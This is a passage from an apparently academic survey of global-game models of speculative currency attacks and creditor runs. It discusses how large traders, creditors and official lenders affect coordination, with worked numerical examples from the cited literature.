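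The signalling effect is the difference between the last two rows. For a well-informed trader, it is 1 − (1 − t + λt) = (1 − λ)t, which is larger when he has less money. Being seen adds 0.2 to the critical state if he has half of the funds and 0.36 if he has a tenth. The larger trader adds less because he had already raised the critical state a good deal without being seen.

For a poorly informed large trader, the signalling effect is λt when λ ≤ t and t²(1 − λ)/(1 − t) when λ > t, so it is largest at λ = t. His move helps the small traders by removing their doubt about whether he will take part. It contains almost no information about the peg, so the name "signalling effect" is a little misleading here.

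When the large trader's own signal is noisy, being seen can also protect the peg. Suppose the small traders' signals are nearly exact, he has half of the funds, and his errors are normal with τ = 0.25. With t = 0.4, the chance of collapse is:

| Strength of the peg, θ | No large trader | Large trader unseen | Large trader seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 76% | 89% |
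| 0.65 | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At θ = 0.40, the small traders have enough money to break the peg by themselves, and they do so if they cannot see the large trader. If they can see him, there is a 3% chance that his signal is too high for him to attack, and when they see him hold back, they stay out too. This protection is small compared with the added danger to stronger pegs. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the overall chance of collapse is 60% without a large trader, 62% with an unseen one and 73% with a visible one.

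### Between the two extremes

For other values of σ/τ, Corsetti and colleagues solve the conditions numerically instead of giving a formula. They set t = 0.4 and σ = 1, assume normal errors, and give the large trader either half or a tenth of the funds. In both cases, as his information improves, θH rises towards 1 and θL falls towards 0, so his move decides the outcome over a wider range of fundamentals.

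The equilibrium conditions also show that being seen widens this range at any level of noise. The large trader is more likely to attack when θ is low, so seeing him attack makes a small trader more confident that θ is at most θH. At the cutoff xA, her confidence after seeing the attack is exactly t. Judging by her signal alone, it must therefore be less than t, which means that more than a share 1 − t of the small traders attack at θH. The same reasoning in reverse shows that fewer than 1 − t of them attack at θL after he refrains. Hence, for any σ and τ,

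θH > 1 − t + λt and θL < (1 − λ)(1 − t).

The bounds in the previous section imply that both inequalities are reversed when moves are simultaneous. So making the large trader visible always raises θH and lowers θL. Corsetti and colleagues drew this conclusion from the extreme cases, but it doesn't depend on them.

The upper critical state is also easier to compute than the five conditions suggest. Write δ for (θH − xA)/σ and substitute the formula for y*. The small traders' condition after an attack becomes

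∫ f(z)A(z) dz (from −∞ to δ) = t ∫ f(z)A(z) dz (from −∞ to ∞),

where A(z) = G(r(δ − z) − G⁻¹(t)) is the large trader's probability of attacking and r = σ/τ. Only t and r enter this equation, apart from the shapes of the errors. Its solution gives θH = 1 − (1 − λ)F(δ), so θH depends on the ratio of the two noises and not on their overall level. For t = 0.4 and normal errors:

| Relative precision r | θH for λ = 0.1 | θH for λ = 0.5 |
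|---|---|---|
| Tends to 0 | 0.640 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.754 | 0.863 |
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Tends to infinity | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The large trader can have a large effect without an extreme advantage in information. When he moves first with a tenth of the funds and a signal exactly as good as any small trader's, the critical state is 0.86, compared with 0.605 in the precise-information limit of the simultaneous game.

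### How far the uniqueness result goes

Corsetti and colleagues prove a weaker result for the sequential game than for the simultaneous game, which was dominance solvable. They find a single equilibrium in trigger strategies when σ/τ tends to zero or infinity, but they do not rule out equilibria in other strategies or repeat the round-by-round elimination.

If the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal errors, the equation for δ has at most one solution, because a small trader with a higher signal is always less confident after an attack. θH is therefore uniquely determined for every r. If the large trader does not attack, there can be several solutions. For example, when t = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and τ shrinks to zero with σ = 3.5τ², values of about 0.04, 0.65 and 0.87 for θL all satisfy the conditions. Since σ/τ tends to zero in this example, Proposition 8 needs a condition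 on τ as well. The ambiguity makes no practical difference, because it concerns what the small traders would do after an error by the large trader so big that it almost never happens.

A related game has a more serious problem. In *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, Kyriazis and Lou (2023) study a leader who knows θ exactly and moves first. A finite number of followers see the leader's move and receive noisy signals of θ. A player who acts gets θ − 1 plus the share of the other players who act, and a player who doesn't act gets zero. A higher θ therefore makes acting more attractive, and whenever θ is above zero, everyone gains if all act.

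They show that this game has only one equilibrium in trigger strategies, whatever the noise. They also ask which actions are rationalizable, meaning that a player could choose them while believing that the others are rational, that the others believe the same of everyone else, and so on. If the followers' signals are noisy enough, the only rationalizable behavior is for the leader to act whenever θ is positive and for all the followers to copy her. If their signals are more precise than a certain level, copying her is still rationalizable, but so is refusing to follow.

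With two followers and θ = 0.2, each player earns 0.2 if all three act. If only one follower joins the leader, that follower loses 0.3. Followers with precise signals already know that θ is about 0.2, so they learn little new about θ from the leader's move, and each may still fear that the other will stay out. The leader can foresee this and may not act, even though she knows that acting together would benefit everyone. As the followers' signals become exact, this can happen at any θ up to 1/4 with two followers, and up to nearly 1/2 with many.

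Kyriazis and Lou describe two opposing effects. The leader's action encourages the followers by showing that θ is favourable, but private information leaves them unsure about each other. Noisier signals strengthen the first effect because the followers have more to learn from the leader. In an extension where the leader's signal is also noisy, several outcomes remain rationalizable as both noise levels shrink to zero in a fixed ratio. Having a leader who is better informed than her followers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a single outcome.

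The same reasoning applies to the currency game. Suppose the large trader knows θ exactly. He never attacks when θ is above 1, so a small trader who sees him attack can be sure that θ is at most 1. If she doubts that he has correctly predicted the other small traders' behaviour, she can be sure of nothing more. Let x̂ be the lowest cutoff that small traders with such doubts could use, and θ̂ the strongest peg that would then fall. At x̂, a small trader is indifferent when

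F((θ̂ − x̂)/σ) / F((1 − x̂)/σ) = t.

If σ is very small, the small trader is almost certain from her own signal that θ is below 1. The denominator is then close to 1, and she learns almost nothing about θ from the large trader's move. The condition is therefore the same as with a poorly informed large trader, so θ̂ = 1 − t + λt.

If t = 0.4 and the large trader holds half of the funds, the peg is therefore sure to fall for θ up to 0.8. Between 0.8 and 1, it may fall or survive, depending on whether the small traders trust him. With normally distributed errors, they can distrust him only if σ is below about 0.13. Above that, they know too little about θ to do so, and elimination leaves only the outcome in which they all follow him. If he holds a tenth of the funds, the limit on σ is about 0.23.

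The equilibrium in Proposition 7 assumes that small traders don't distrust the large trader's judgment. In any equilibrium, the large trader knows the small traders' strategies, so if he attacks, he must have good reason to think that enough of them will join. A small trader who holds back has to believe that the large trader has misjudged the others. It would be natural to believe this of an unknown fund attacking for the first time, but strange if the large trader were a famous investor whose attacks others had always joined.

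### Can a leader with no money command the market?

Taken literally, Proposition 7 implies that a trader with a millionth of the funds could bring down any peg that the whole market could break. As λ goes to zero, the formula for θH does not reduce to the case without a large trader. With t = 0.4 and r = 1, θH tends to 0.844, while its value without a large trader is 0.6.

Corsetti and colleagues acknowledge that size is irrelevant in this case and say that the "signalling ability" that comes with it matters instead. But in the model, this ability does not come from size. The small traders could be just as visible as the large trader, but the model assumes that each of them ignores the effect of her own move, so only he takes his influence into account. A trader with almost no money could play this role only if the market already watched him and knew how good his information was.

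His stake would also be tiny, but in the model the small traders still have reason to believe him. He cannot reverse his position, and he profits only if the peg falls, so even a very small stake gives him a reason not to attack a peg he expects to survive. In a real market, he might be able to sell, wait for his followers to push the price down, and buy back before the attack failed. He would then have a reason to start attacks he expected to fail, and the small traders would have a reason to ignore him unless he had a lot to lose.

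If the small traders' signals are precise and they do not trust him, the strongest peg that he is sure to break is 1 − t + λt, which tends to 1 − t as his funds tend to zero. With t = 0.4, a leader with 1% of the market can count on raising the critical state only from 0.6 to 0.604. Raising it further, up to 1, depends on his followers' confidence that the others will follow too. It is hard to see how a trader with hardly any money could inspire that confidence except through a long record of being right.

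### Is the result trivial?

In a footnote to *Dynamic Speculative Attacks*, Chamley (2002) dismissed the sequential game in an earlier version of Corsetti and colleagues' paper, writing that, given the model's assumption, the outcome was "trivial with the large player moving first".

Proposition 7 is unsurprising, since everyone can see a perfectly informed trader's move and copy it for free. Proposition 8 is more surprising, because the small traders still have a coordination problem after the large trader has moved. A poorly informed leader with a tenth of the funds raises the critical state only to 0.64, so between 0.64 and 1 the peg survives even though a joint attack would break it. If Kyriazis and Lou's argument is right, even a perfectly informed leader is not guaranteed to succeed.

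Chamley objected more broadly to global games because traders in a real attack watch each other and react. He argued that when there are several periods, what traders learn early on can remove either those who are sure to attack or those who are sure to stay out, and the method needs both. An attack by a perfectly informed large trader removes those who are sure to stay out. Nobody can then believe that θ is above 1, so no signal is high enough to make a small trader stay out regardless of what the others do, and the elimination of strategies can start from only one end.

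Chamley's model has no large trader. The exchange rate can move within a band, and small speculators learn from its movements how many others are ready to attack. The model always has an equilibrium without an attack, and sometimes one with an attack. More periods in which to learn make an attack possible under a wider range of beliefs. Learning from others can therefore help speculators coordinate without a leader, though it does not ensure that they will.

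### Should large positions be public?

After the financial turmoil of 1998, official bodies including the Financial Stability Forum called for banks and hedge funds to disclose more about their positions, though the private sector was less enthusiastic. These bodies reasoned partly that funds would be wary of building large speculative positions if they knew that everyone would find out.

In the sequential game, by contrast, the peg becomes more fragile if the market learns about a large trader's attack while others can still join it. In the precise-information limit with t = 0.4, the critical state for a well-informed trader with a tenth of the funds rises from 0.64 to 1. A laboratory study co-written by Cheung gives some support for the direction of this effect, since attacks succeeded more often when speculators could see the market's net speculative position.

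The model does not show that disclosure rules are dangerous, because its large trader already wants to be seen. An early and visible attack brings in the small traders, so he would announce his position even if no rule required it. A rule can matter only for a trader who prefers to hide, and the model has no such trader because the large trader's sales do not move the price against him. Corsetti and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a real trader might keep quiet until his position was complete, or even afterwards if he had borrowed heavily to buy assets that were hard to sell. A disclosure rule might discourage him from building the position at all, as regulators hoped, but the model cannot measure that effect.

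The effect in the model comes from news that arrives in the short interval between the large trader's move and the small traders' decisions. A report published three months later would be too late to start a rush, though it might still show the market which traders are worth watching. News that a large trader is not attacking can also calm a market, as it did in the 3% of cases at θ = 0.40.

The central bank also does nothing between the two periods, although it would presumably see the attack too. If it raised interest rates before the small traders decide, this would work best when they still doubt that the attack will succeed. Suppose the higher rates increase their cost of attack from 0.4 to 0.6 but tell them nothing new about θ. If the leader is poorly informed and has half of the funds, the critical state θH falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If he is much better informed and the small traders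 trust him, θH stays at 1, because they are almost certain of success and would join at any cost below the full gain.

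## Hidden positions, late attacks and attacks over time

In the two-period game, the large trader moves first because waiting gains him nothing and everyone can see his move. In real currency markets, a trader who waits saves the interest on a short position, and others may not see his trades because banks deal with their customers in private. Traders can also try again after an attack fails. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (2002), in *The Role of Large Players in Currency Crises*, left open whether a large player gains more by signalling his trades or by building his position quietly before prices move against him.

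### Attacking early or joining at the end

Bjønnes, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *'Large' versus 'small' players*, give the large trader a reason to wait. They built the model to interpret trading data from Norway and Sweden. The small traders have total funds of 1, and the large trader can borrow up to L. In this model λ is the amount the large trader chooses to sell before the small traders decide, not his share of all funds.

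Early sales cost t per unit, as before. If the attack succeeds, the large trader can sell the remaining L − λ at the last moment, when he pays almost no interest (the model sets this cost to zero). With probability q, the currency falls before he sells, and his late sales earn nothing. Small traders cannot join late because they lack the necessary systems and direct line to a bank's trading room.

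The small traders do not see his early sales separately. Each sees one number,

x = θ − λ + σε,

so she cannot tell a weak peg from a stronger one that he is already attacking. Bjønnes and colleagues chose this as a compromise between perfect observation and none. Rumours about large trades do circulate, but a large trader gains if others believe he is selling, so small traders have reason to distrust them.

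The peg falls if the small traders' attack is at least θ − λ, the strength that remains after his early sales. Write m for the critical value of this remaining strength. The critical-mass and cutoff conditions are then those of a market of small traders with m in place of θ*, so m = 1 − t and

θ* = 1 − t + λ.

If the large trader sells everything early, this threshold is the same as the one for a visible but poorly informed leader, in units where the small traders' funds equal 1. In both cases his sales add money to the attack without changing what the small traders believe about the strength that remains.

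The derivation treats all values of θ − λ as equally likely. That is not quite right, because λ depends on the large trader's signal, and a small trader who worked out his strategy would know that some values are less likely than others. The formula is a good approximation when the large trader's signal is much more precise than the small trader's.

The large trader chooses λ to maximise

G((1 − t + λ − y)/τ) × [L(1 − q) + λq] − tλ.

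The first factor is the chance of success, and the bracket is his expected gain from success. Moving one unit from late to early costs him t for certain. In return, he no longer risks being too late with that unit, and the whole attack becomes more likely to succeed.

Bjønnes and colleagues prove that he sells everything early if t is low enough and nothing early if t is high enough. In between he may sell only part. Suppose L = 0.5, q = 0.1, his errors are normal with τ = 0.1, and his signal is 0.8:

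| Cost of attack t | Early sales λ | Critical state θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |

The large speculator sells everything early at t = 0.05, because selling early costs less than the risk of being late. At t = 0.2, selling early costs more, so he sells only as much early as he needs to be fairly sure of success.

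From there to t = 0.6, a higher cost makes him sell more early. Higher interest rates discourage him by making early sales more expensive and reducing his chance of success. But higher rates also drive away small traders, so the attack depends more on his own money, and in this range that effect outweighs the other two. At a cost of about 0.66 he gives up and the critical state drops sharply. If the peg's true strength is 0.8, raising t from 0.2 to 0.6 does not save it, but raising t to 0.7 does. The central bank knows neither his signal nor his credit limit, so it cannot tell how far it has to raise interest rates.

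Bjønnes and colleagues could not rule out that a higher t raises θ* as well as λ. Under their formula, it can. With L = 0.1, q = 0.5, τ = 0.02 and a signal of 0.15, raising t from 0.85 to 0.90 increases the large trader's early sales from 0.03 to 0.08 and θ* from 0.182 to 0.184. The increase in θ* is tiny, and the example requires very expensive attacks and a large trader with little money.

He also waits when the peg looks very weak. With L = 0.5 and t = 0.4, he sells 0.39 early on a signal of 0.8 but nothing early on a signal of 0.3, because the small traders will almost certainly break that peg without him. So a large trader who joins an attack last may have been unnecessary to it.

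This conclusion depends partly on the model's assumption that late sales can never decide the outcome. Bjønnes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that other traders withdraw from an attack that seems to be failing, which leaves the large trader too little time to rescue it. If he could rescue it, waiting would be more attractive to him, and the small traders would have to guess whether he would join the attack.

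### Several large traders

Bjønnes and colleagues sketch a version with several large traders who all see the same signal and whose costs rise more than proportionally with the amount they sell early. Each would like another to pay for the early attack. An equilibrium exists, though it may require the traders to randomise, and there may be more than one equilibrium. As before, nobody sells early if the cost is high enough. Higher interest rates are less likely to increase total speculation than with a single large trader, because each trader's own sales matter less.

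Splitting up the large trader in the example shows how strong this free-riding can be. With t still at 0.4 per unit and the signal at 0.8, a single large trader sells 0.39 early. If two traders have 0.25 each, they sell 0.35 between them in one equilibrium. If ten traders have 0.05 each, none of them sells early, whatever the others do. The critical state is then 0.6, so a peg of strength 0.8 survives, although the single trader would have broken it.

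Large traders who move one after another face a different problem. In Dasgupta's 1999 herding model, a fixed number of players decide in turn whether to invest, and each sees what the earlier ones did. Investing is profitable only if the state of the world is good and every player invests. Each player therefore learns from those before her and knows that her investment will encourage those after her.

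Players grow more optimistic as more of their predecessors invest. Whether they ignore their own signals depends on how bad those signals can be. Suppose a failed investment loses as much as a successful one gains, so the last player needs at least a 50% chance of a good state to invest. If the worst possible signal triples the odds of a bad state, she invests regardless of her signal once her predecessors' decisions have raised her probability of a good state to 75%. But with normally distributed errors, some signal is always bad enough to stop her. Players then keep using their own information, but they can still become more optimistic than all the signals together would justify.

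The first player has the hardest decision because any of her successors can ruin the investment, and the decision gets harder as the number of successors grows. If an attack needs every large fund to join, adding another fund can therefore make the attack less likely to start. The single leader in the currency game has an easier decision because he only needs enough of his followers to join.

### When small traders pay for waiting

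Small traders in the two-period game all wait because waiting costs them nothing. *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta, 2001) includes a cost of delay, d. It models investors in a risky project, but the game has the same structure as a currency attack by small traders. If the project succeeds, those who act early receive 1 − t and those who act late receive 1 − d − t. If it fails, both groups lose t. Those who wait receive a noisy signal of how many others acted early, and nobody can undo an early move.

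When all signals become very precise, the result has a simple form. A trader who waits will learn almost exactly whether the attack is going to succeed. If P is her current estimate of its chance, acting now is worth P − t and waiting is worth P(1 − d − t). These are equal when P = t/(t + d), and at the critical state this is also the share of traders who wait. Of those who wait, a share t/(1 − d) still stay out in the end. The total share that never attacks is therefore

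t²/((t + d)(1 − d)),

and the peg falls if the rest are enough to break it.

With t = 0.4 and d = 0.3, about 43% attack early and another 24% join later, so the peg falls for θ up to 0.67, compared with 0.6 when everyone moves together early. If d is close to zero, everyone waits, so there is no early attack to observe. If d is close to 0.6, those who wait have nothing left to gain. In both cases the critical state returns to 0.6. The peg is most fragile when the cost of delay is moderate, because the more confident traders then attack early and the rest can still gain by joining later.

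This works only if traders choose their own timing. If half of them must act early and the other half late, the critical state is only 0.51 in the same example. Dasgupta's game has one equilibrium in trigger strategies when the traders' signals are precise enough, but he could not rule out equilibria in other strategies. Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart studied players who keep learning individually. They found that delays disappear when signals are precise, and that coordination succeeds with high probability whenever it is socially efficient.

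When traders can delay at a cost, small traders can therefore partly fill the role of a leader. This also weakens the argument that a large trader must move first, since he could learn something from small traders who have already attacked. Dasgupta's model has no large trader, so it does not show whether he or the small traders would move first.

### Watching an attack while it builds

Seeing others act can also bring back multiple equilibria. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021), traders watch an attack form and can still join or leave it. The main example is a queue outside a bank that has not yet opened. An equilibrium is a queue that nobody wants to join or leave, given what they can see of it.

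In the simplest version, each trader receives a private signal of the attack's size A minus the strength θ it has to overcome:

z = A − θ + σε.

She attacks if z is above a cutoff z*. With normal errors, the size of the attack must satisfy

A = Φ((A − θ − z*)/σ).

A appears on both sides because a larger attack produces higher signals, and higher signals produce a larger attack. An increase in A raises the right-hand side by at most 0.399/σ times as much. If σ is above 0.399, the right-hand side therefore rises by less than A does, and each θ has one attack size. If σ is below 0.399, or equivalently the precision 1/σ² is above 2π, several sizes can be consistent with the same θ and cutoff. With σ = 0.2 and θ + z* = 0.5, for example, attacks by 0.7%, 50% and 99.3% of traders all satisfy the equation. Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that the game has multiple equilibria at such precisions, even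 though every signal is private.

More precise signals of θ alone do not have this effect. They leave a trader at the cutoff as unsure as before about how many others will attack, which she can learn directly from signals of A.

The small traders in Bjønnes and colleagues' model also observe part of the attack, but only the part the large trader has already committed. Their own decisions don't change the signal, so the cutoff is unique at any level of noise. If the signal also included the small traders' current sales, it would be Grafenhofer and Kuhle's signal with the sign reversed, and several equilibria would be possible once σ fell below about 0.4. Dasgupta's late movers, like these small traders, observe earlier moves that are already final.

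How closely this fits a currency market depends on how easily traders can back out. People queuing outside a bank can leave at no cost before it opens, but a short seller who backs out pays dealing costs even if the price has not moved.

### When the overvaluation grows

In the models so far, a peg may or may not fall. In Li and Milne's *The Role of Large Players in a Dynamic Currency Attack Game* (2007), the peg is certain to fall, but the timing is uncertain. Li and Milne adapted Abreu and Brunnermeier's model of stock-market bubbles, in which traders know that a price is too high but not how long others have known it.

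The currency starts to become overvalued at some unknown date, and the overvaluation grows by g each month. Small traders find out one after another over η months, and none of them knows how early she is. The bank gives up when attackers have used up its reserves k. An attacker gains the overvaluation that has built up by then but pays interest of c for every month she has been attacking. A trader who attacks too early therefore pays too much interest, while one who attacks after the collapse gets nothing.

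Suppose all small traders wait w months after finding out. The peg then falls kη + w months after the overvaluation began. At the moment a trader plans to attack, the chance of collapse per month is 1/(kη). She is willing to start if this chance, multiplied by the accumulated overvaluation g(kη + w), equals the monthly cost c. The peg therefore lasts

kη + w = ckη/g

months if c is at least g. If c is lower, traders attack as soon as they find out and it lasts kη months.

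A large trader with funds λ < k now joins the small traders. He knows exactly when the overvaluation began, and nobody sees him attack. He can attack as soon as his money and the small traders' together reach k, or he can wait until the small traders have almost enough without him, which gives the overvaluation more time to grow. But if he waits, more orders arrive than the bank can fill, and chance decides who gets the dollars.

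Suppose η = 10 months, k = 0.5, λ = 0.1 (with the small traders' funds equal to 1) and g = 1% a month:

| Monthly cost of attacking | Collapse without the large trader | Collapse with the large trader |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | After 10 months | After 8 months |
| 0.9% | After 5 months | After 5.4 months |
| 0.5% | After 5 months | After 5 months |

In general, the large trader speeds up the collapse if c/g is above k/(k − λ), which is 1.25 here. When attacking is expensive, the small traders wait a long time, so the overvaluation is already large and he would lose more by sharing the gain than he would win by waiting. His early attack also shortens their wait from five months to four. He delays the collapse if c/g is between k/(k + λ) (0.83 here) and 1. He then waits for a larger devaluation, and the small traders also wait longer because they expect to share the gain with him. Below 0.83, he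 has no effect on the date.

Li and Milne do not cover ratios between 1 and 1.25, where their conditions imply that neither pattern is stable. If the small traders expect the large trader to attack early, they wait so little that he prefers to hold out. If they expect him to hold out, they wait so long that he prefers to attack early.

Both effects depend on how the bank fills orders at the end. If it filled all of them, the large trader would lose nothing by waiting until the last moment, so he would always wait. The peg would then fall exactly when it would have fallen without him.

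Li and Milne's later versions reach different conclusions about the effect of information. In *A Large Trader in Bubbles and Crashes* (2010), a wealthy large trader with very noisy information can greatly delay the collapse and make its date harder to predict. In the published article, *The role of a large trader in a dynamic currency attack model* (2014), a perfectly informed large trader makes small traders attack sooner and speeds up the collapse, and only one with noisy information may delay it. It also finds that a precisely informed large trader tends to attack after the small traders, while a poorly informed one may attack before or after them. A large trader can therefore bring a collapse forward without leading the attack, because the others attack sooner when they expect him to join. The 2007 paper's finding that a perfectly informed trader delays the collapse is therefore not robust.

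### After an attack fails

In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, small traders can attack repeatedly and receive new private information about a fixed θ over time. If the peg survives an attack, everyone learns that it was too strong for that attack.

With a flat prior, a second attack is impossible once the first has failed. Suppose t = 0.4, so the first attack breaks every peg of strength up to 0.6. If the peg survives, all traders know that θ is above 0.6, and a second attack would need a new critical state above 0.6. Let b be the probability that θ is at most 0.6, based on the marginal trader's signal alone. Her indifference condition then puts the new critical state at 0.6(1 − b), which is below 0.6. More precise signals reduce b but cannot make the second attack possible.

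A shared prior belief changes this. In the earlier example, where traders expected θ to be about 0.8, the first attack broke only pegs with strength up to 0.45. As traders gather more private information, they rely less on that optimistic belief, and the strength of the strongest peg a new attack could break approaches 0.6. A peg of strength 0.55 may therefore survive the first attack and fall to a later one.

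The peg may also survive for good. After the first failure, no trader is sure that the peg will fall without her, so there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. Angeletos and colleagues find that if traders are initially optimistic enough about the peg, there can be any number of equilibria, which differ in how many attacks occur and when. Periods in which no attack is possible alternate with periods in which one could happen but need not. The fundamentals may then determine whether a peg eventually falls, but not when.

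Unobserved changes in θ can limit this freedom. A trader with a very low signal may think the peg has weakened since it survived, and attack regardless of what she expects others to do. If private signals are precise enough, this can restore a single outcome in each period. But when the changes are small, the game still has an equilibrium close to each equilibrium of the game without them. The game has no large trader, but if it had one whose sales everyone noticed, those sales could plausibly determine when the next attack happens.

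### From one country to another

Small traders can also learn about the large trader from a crisis. In *A Large Speculator in Contagious Currency Crises* (Taketa, 2004), traders can attack country A and then country B, whose economies are unrelated. The large speculator is either a "bull" with a low cost of attack or a "chicken" with a higher one, and the small traders do not know which. Before moving on to country B, they learn how strong A's peg was and whether it fell.

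If A's peg was very weak or very strong, the small speculators learn nothing about the large speculator from whether it fell. Between the two critical states, the peg fell only if he attacked, and a bull is more likely to attack than a chicken. A crisis in that range therefore makes the small speculators think he is probably a bull. They then attack B more readily, and so does he, because he expects more of them to join.

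For comparison, Taketa replaces the large speculator with many small ones who have the same total funds and are either all bulls or all chickens. Suppose this group has 15% of the funds, bulls and the other traders have a cost of 0.4, chickens have a cost of 0.8, and both types are equally likely at first. When signals are nearly exact, Taketa's equations give these critical states:

| | One large speculator | Many small speculators |
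|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.583 | 0.570 |
| Country B, after a crisis in A that revealed something | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| Country B, after A survived and this revealed something | 0.573 | 0.540 |

(For the large speculator, the last two rows assume that A's strength was at the upper critical state, where its fate is most revealing.)

The large speculator makes country A more fragile, for the same reasons as in a single country. But a crisis in A affects country B less when he is present. Whether A has a crisis changes the critical state in B by 0.025 with him and by 0.060 without him.

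This happens because one person's decision reveals less about his type than a crowd's decisions reveal about theirs. His signal contains an error, so a bull sometimes stays out and a chicken sometimes attacks. In the example, a crisis at the upper critical state raises the probability that he is a bull only from 50% to 75%. In a large group, individual errors cancel out. For a range of strengths, A's peg falls if the group are bulls and survives if they are chickens, so the outcome reveals their type completely.

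Taketa also finds that, after a crisis in A, B is safer with the large speculator than without him, provided he is not too large. In the example, the figure for B is 0.598 with him, just below the 0.600 without him. If he had 20% of the funds, it would be 0.605, and B would be slightly more fragile with him.

These measures leave out how often contagion can start. When signals are precise, the outcome in A reveals something only over a narrow range of A's strength, but with these numbers that range is two and a half times as wide for the large speculator as for the group. He makes each episode of contagion milder but lets it start from more states of country A. A speculator planning to attack B would also have a reason to attack A just to look like a bull. That motive is absent from Taketa's equilibrium, and because B's strength could be anywhere on the real line, a changed reputation has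 a negligible chance of mattering there.

Contagion in this model requires a surprise. Taketa suggests this as one reason Argentina's long-expected collapse in 2002 spread less than the Asian crisis of 1997. The model also implies a trade-off for regulators. Making the large speculator reveal his type would end contagion, because there would be nothing left to learn about him. But if he turned out to be a bull, the critical state in both countries would rise to 0.613. Breaking him up into small speculators would lower country A's critical state from 0.583 to 0.570, but it would make contagion stronger.

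## Large players who want the regime to survive

Almost all the large traders discussed so far want the peg to fall. The exception is the pension fund whose shares would lose value in a devaluation. Corsetti and colleagues expect a large fund of that kind to make attacks less likely.

This effect is easy to calculate if the fund is much better informed than the small traders. If the peg breaks only because the fund sells, the fund gains 1 − D − t from selling, where D is again the loss on its shares. With t = 0.4, this is negative when D is above 0.6, and the fund then sells only if the small traders will break the peg without it. They must therefore break it with their own 1 − λ of the money, and the critical state is (1 − λ)(1 − t). If the fund controls 30% of the money, the peg falls for θ up to 0.42. It falls for θ up to 0.60 with only small traders, and up to 0.72 with an equally large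 and well-informed speculator instead of the fund.

This fund protects the peg just by not selling. A large lender can go further and supply money, and a central bank can make attacking more expensive.

### A large creditor among small ones

A firm with many creditors can face a run much like an attack on a currency. If enough creditors demand their money early, the firm fails, even if it could have repaid everyone later. Takeda (2003), in *The Influence of Large Creditors on Creditor Coordination*, studies this problem with one large creditor who holds a share λ of the loans. Each creditor sees a private signal of the firm's strength θ, and all decide at the same time whether to continue lending.

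Suppose each creditor is owed 100 dollars. A creditor who stops lending seizes collateral worth 70 dollars. One who continues gets 100 if the firm survives and 50 if it fails. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 40%, a threshold Takeda calls κ. In the simplest case, the firm fails if the share of loans withdrawn is at least θ.

This is the currency game in mirror image. Continuing to lend takes the place of attacking, κ takes the place of t, and the firm survives if more than 1 − θ of the loans stay in place. There is again a single equilibrium, which repeated elimination of dominated strategies finds. With very precise signals and κ = 0.4, the firm fails for θ up to:

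| Large creditor's share λ | Much worse informed | Equally well informed, normal errors | Much better informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.395 | 0.360 |
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.343 | 0.280 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.246 | 0.200 |

Small creditors continue lending to weaker firms when a large creditor is present, just as small traders in the currency game attack stronger pegs when a large trader is present. Takeda concludes that the firm is always safer if the large creditor is bigger or relatively better informed.

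His proof about the effect of size contains a sign error. He argues that δ, the marginal small creditor's position relative to the critical state, never falls as λ rises, but his own equation implies that it does fall when the large creditor is small. The conclusion is still almost right, because the bound on the size effect in the currency game carries over. A bigger share therefore makes the firm safer at any fixed, positive ratio of the two noises. The large creditor's size makes no difference only when he is much worse informed and λ is at most κ.

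The large creditor helps the firm because he can commit a large block of money to the outcome that pays all the creditors best, just as the large speculator does for other speculators. He doesn't need to be loyal to the firm to do this. If he stops lending, he gets his 70 dollars whether or not the firm survives. Takeda expects quite different results if the large creditor could profit from the bankruptcy.

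A firm's main bank often decides before the other creditors, who can see what it does. In this setting, Stadler and Schuele (2005), in *Signalling Effects of a Large Player in a Global Game of Creditor Coordination*, find that the bank's influence depends on its relative size and the relative precision of its information. They also derive conditions under which small creditors copy its decision.

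Applying the results for a visible speculator to Takeda's payoffs shows how strong this influence can be. If the main bank is much better informed and continues lending, the small creditors follow, and any firm with θ above 0 survives. If it is much worse informed and holds half of the loans, firms with θ above 0.2 survive when it continues lending, but only those above 0.7 survive when it stops. With no main bank, the threshold is 0.4. In Stadler and Schuele's setting, a firm therefore has reason to worry about depending on one visible lender, even one that wants it to succeed.

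### Official lenders

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, usually supplies only a small part of the money a country needs. It expects its programmes to encourage private lenders to supply the rest, an effect known as catalytic finance. Corsetti, Guimaraes and Roubini (2006) model this effect in *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*. They find that a limited loan, available if needed, raises the number of investors willing to lend at any given level of fundamentals. The lender's influence increases with the amount it can lend and the precision of its information.

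Adding an official lender to the creditor game shows how a small loan can do this. Suppose small creditors hold all of a country's debt and κ is still 0.4. The official lender holds none of the debt but can provide new money equal to a fraction a of it. If it does, the country survives as long as withdrawals are below θ + a. At the critical state, 40% of the creditors withdraw, as they would without the official lender. If the official lender is much better informed than they are, the critical state is therefore

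θ* = κ − a.

With a = 0.1, the country survives if θ is above 0.3 instead of 0.4. Without the loan, almost all creditors of a country at θ = 0.35 withdraw if their signals are very precise, leaving a gap of about 65% of the debt. The loan could fill less than a sixth of that gap. But when creditors expect the loan, almost all of them stay, and the country hardly needs to use it.

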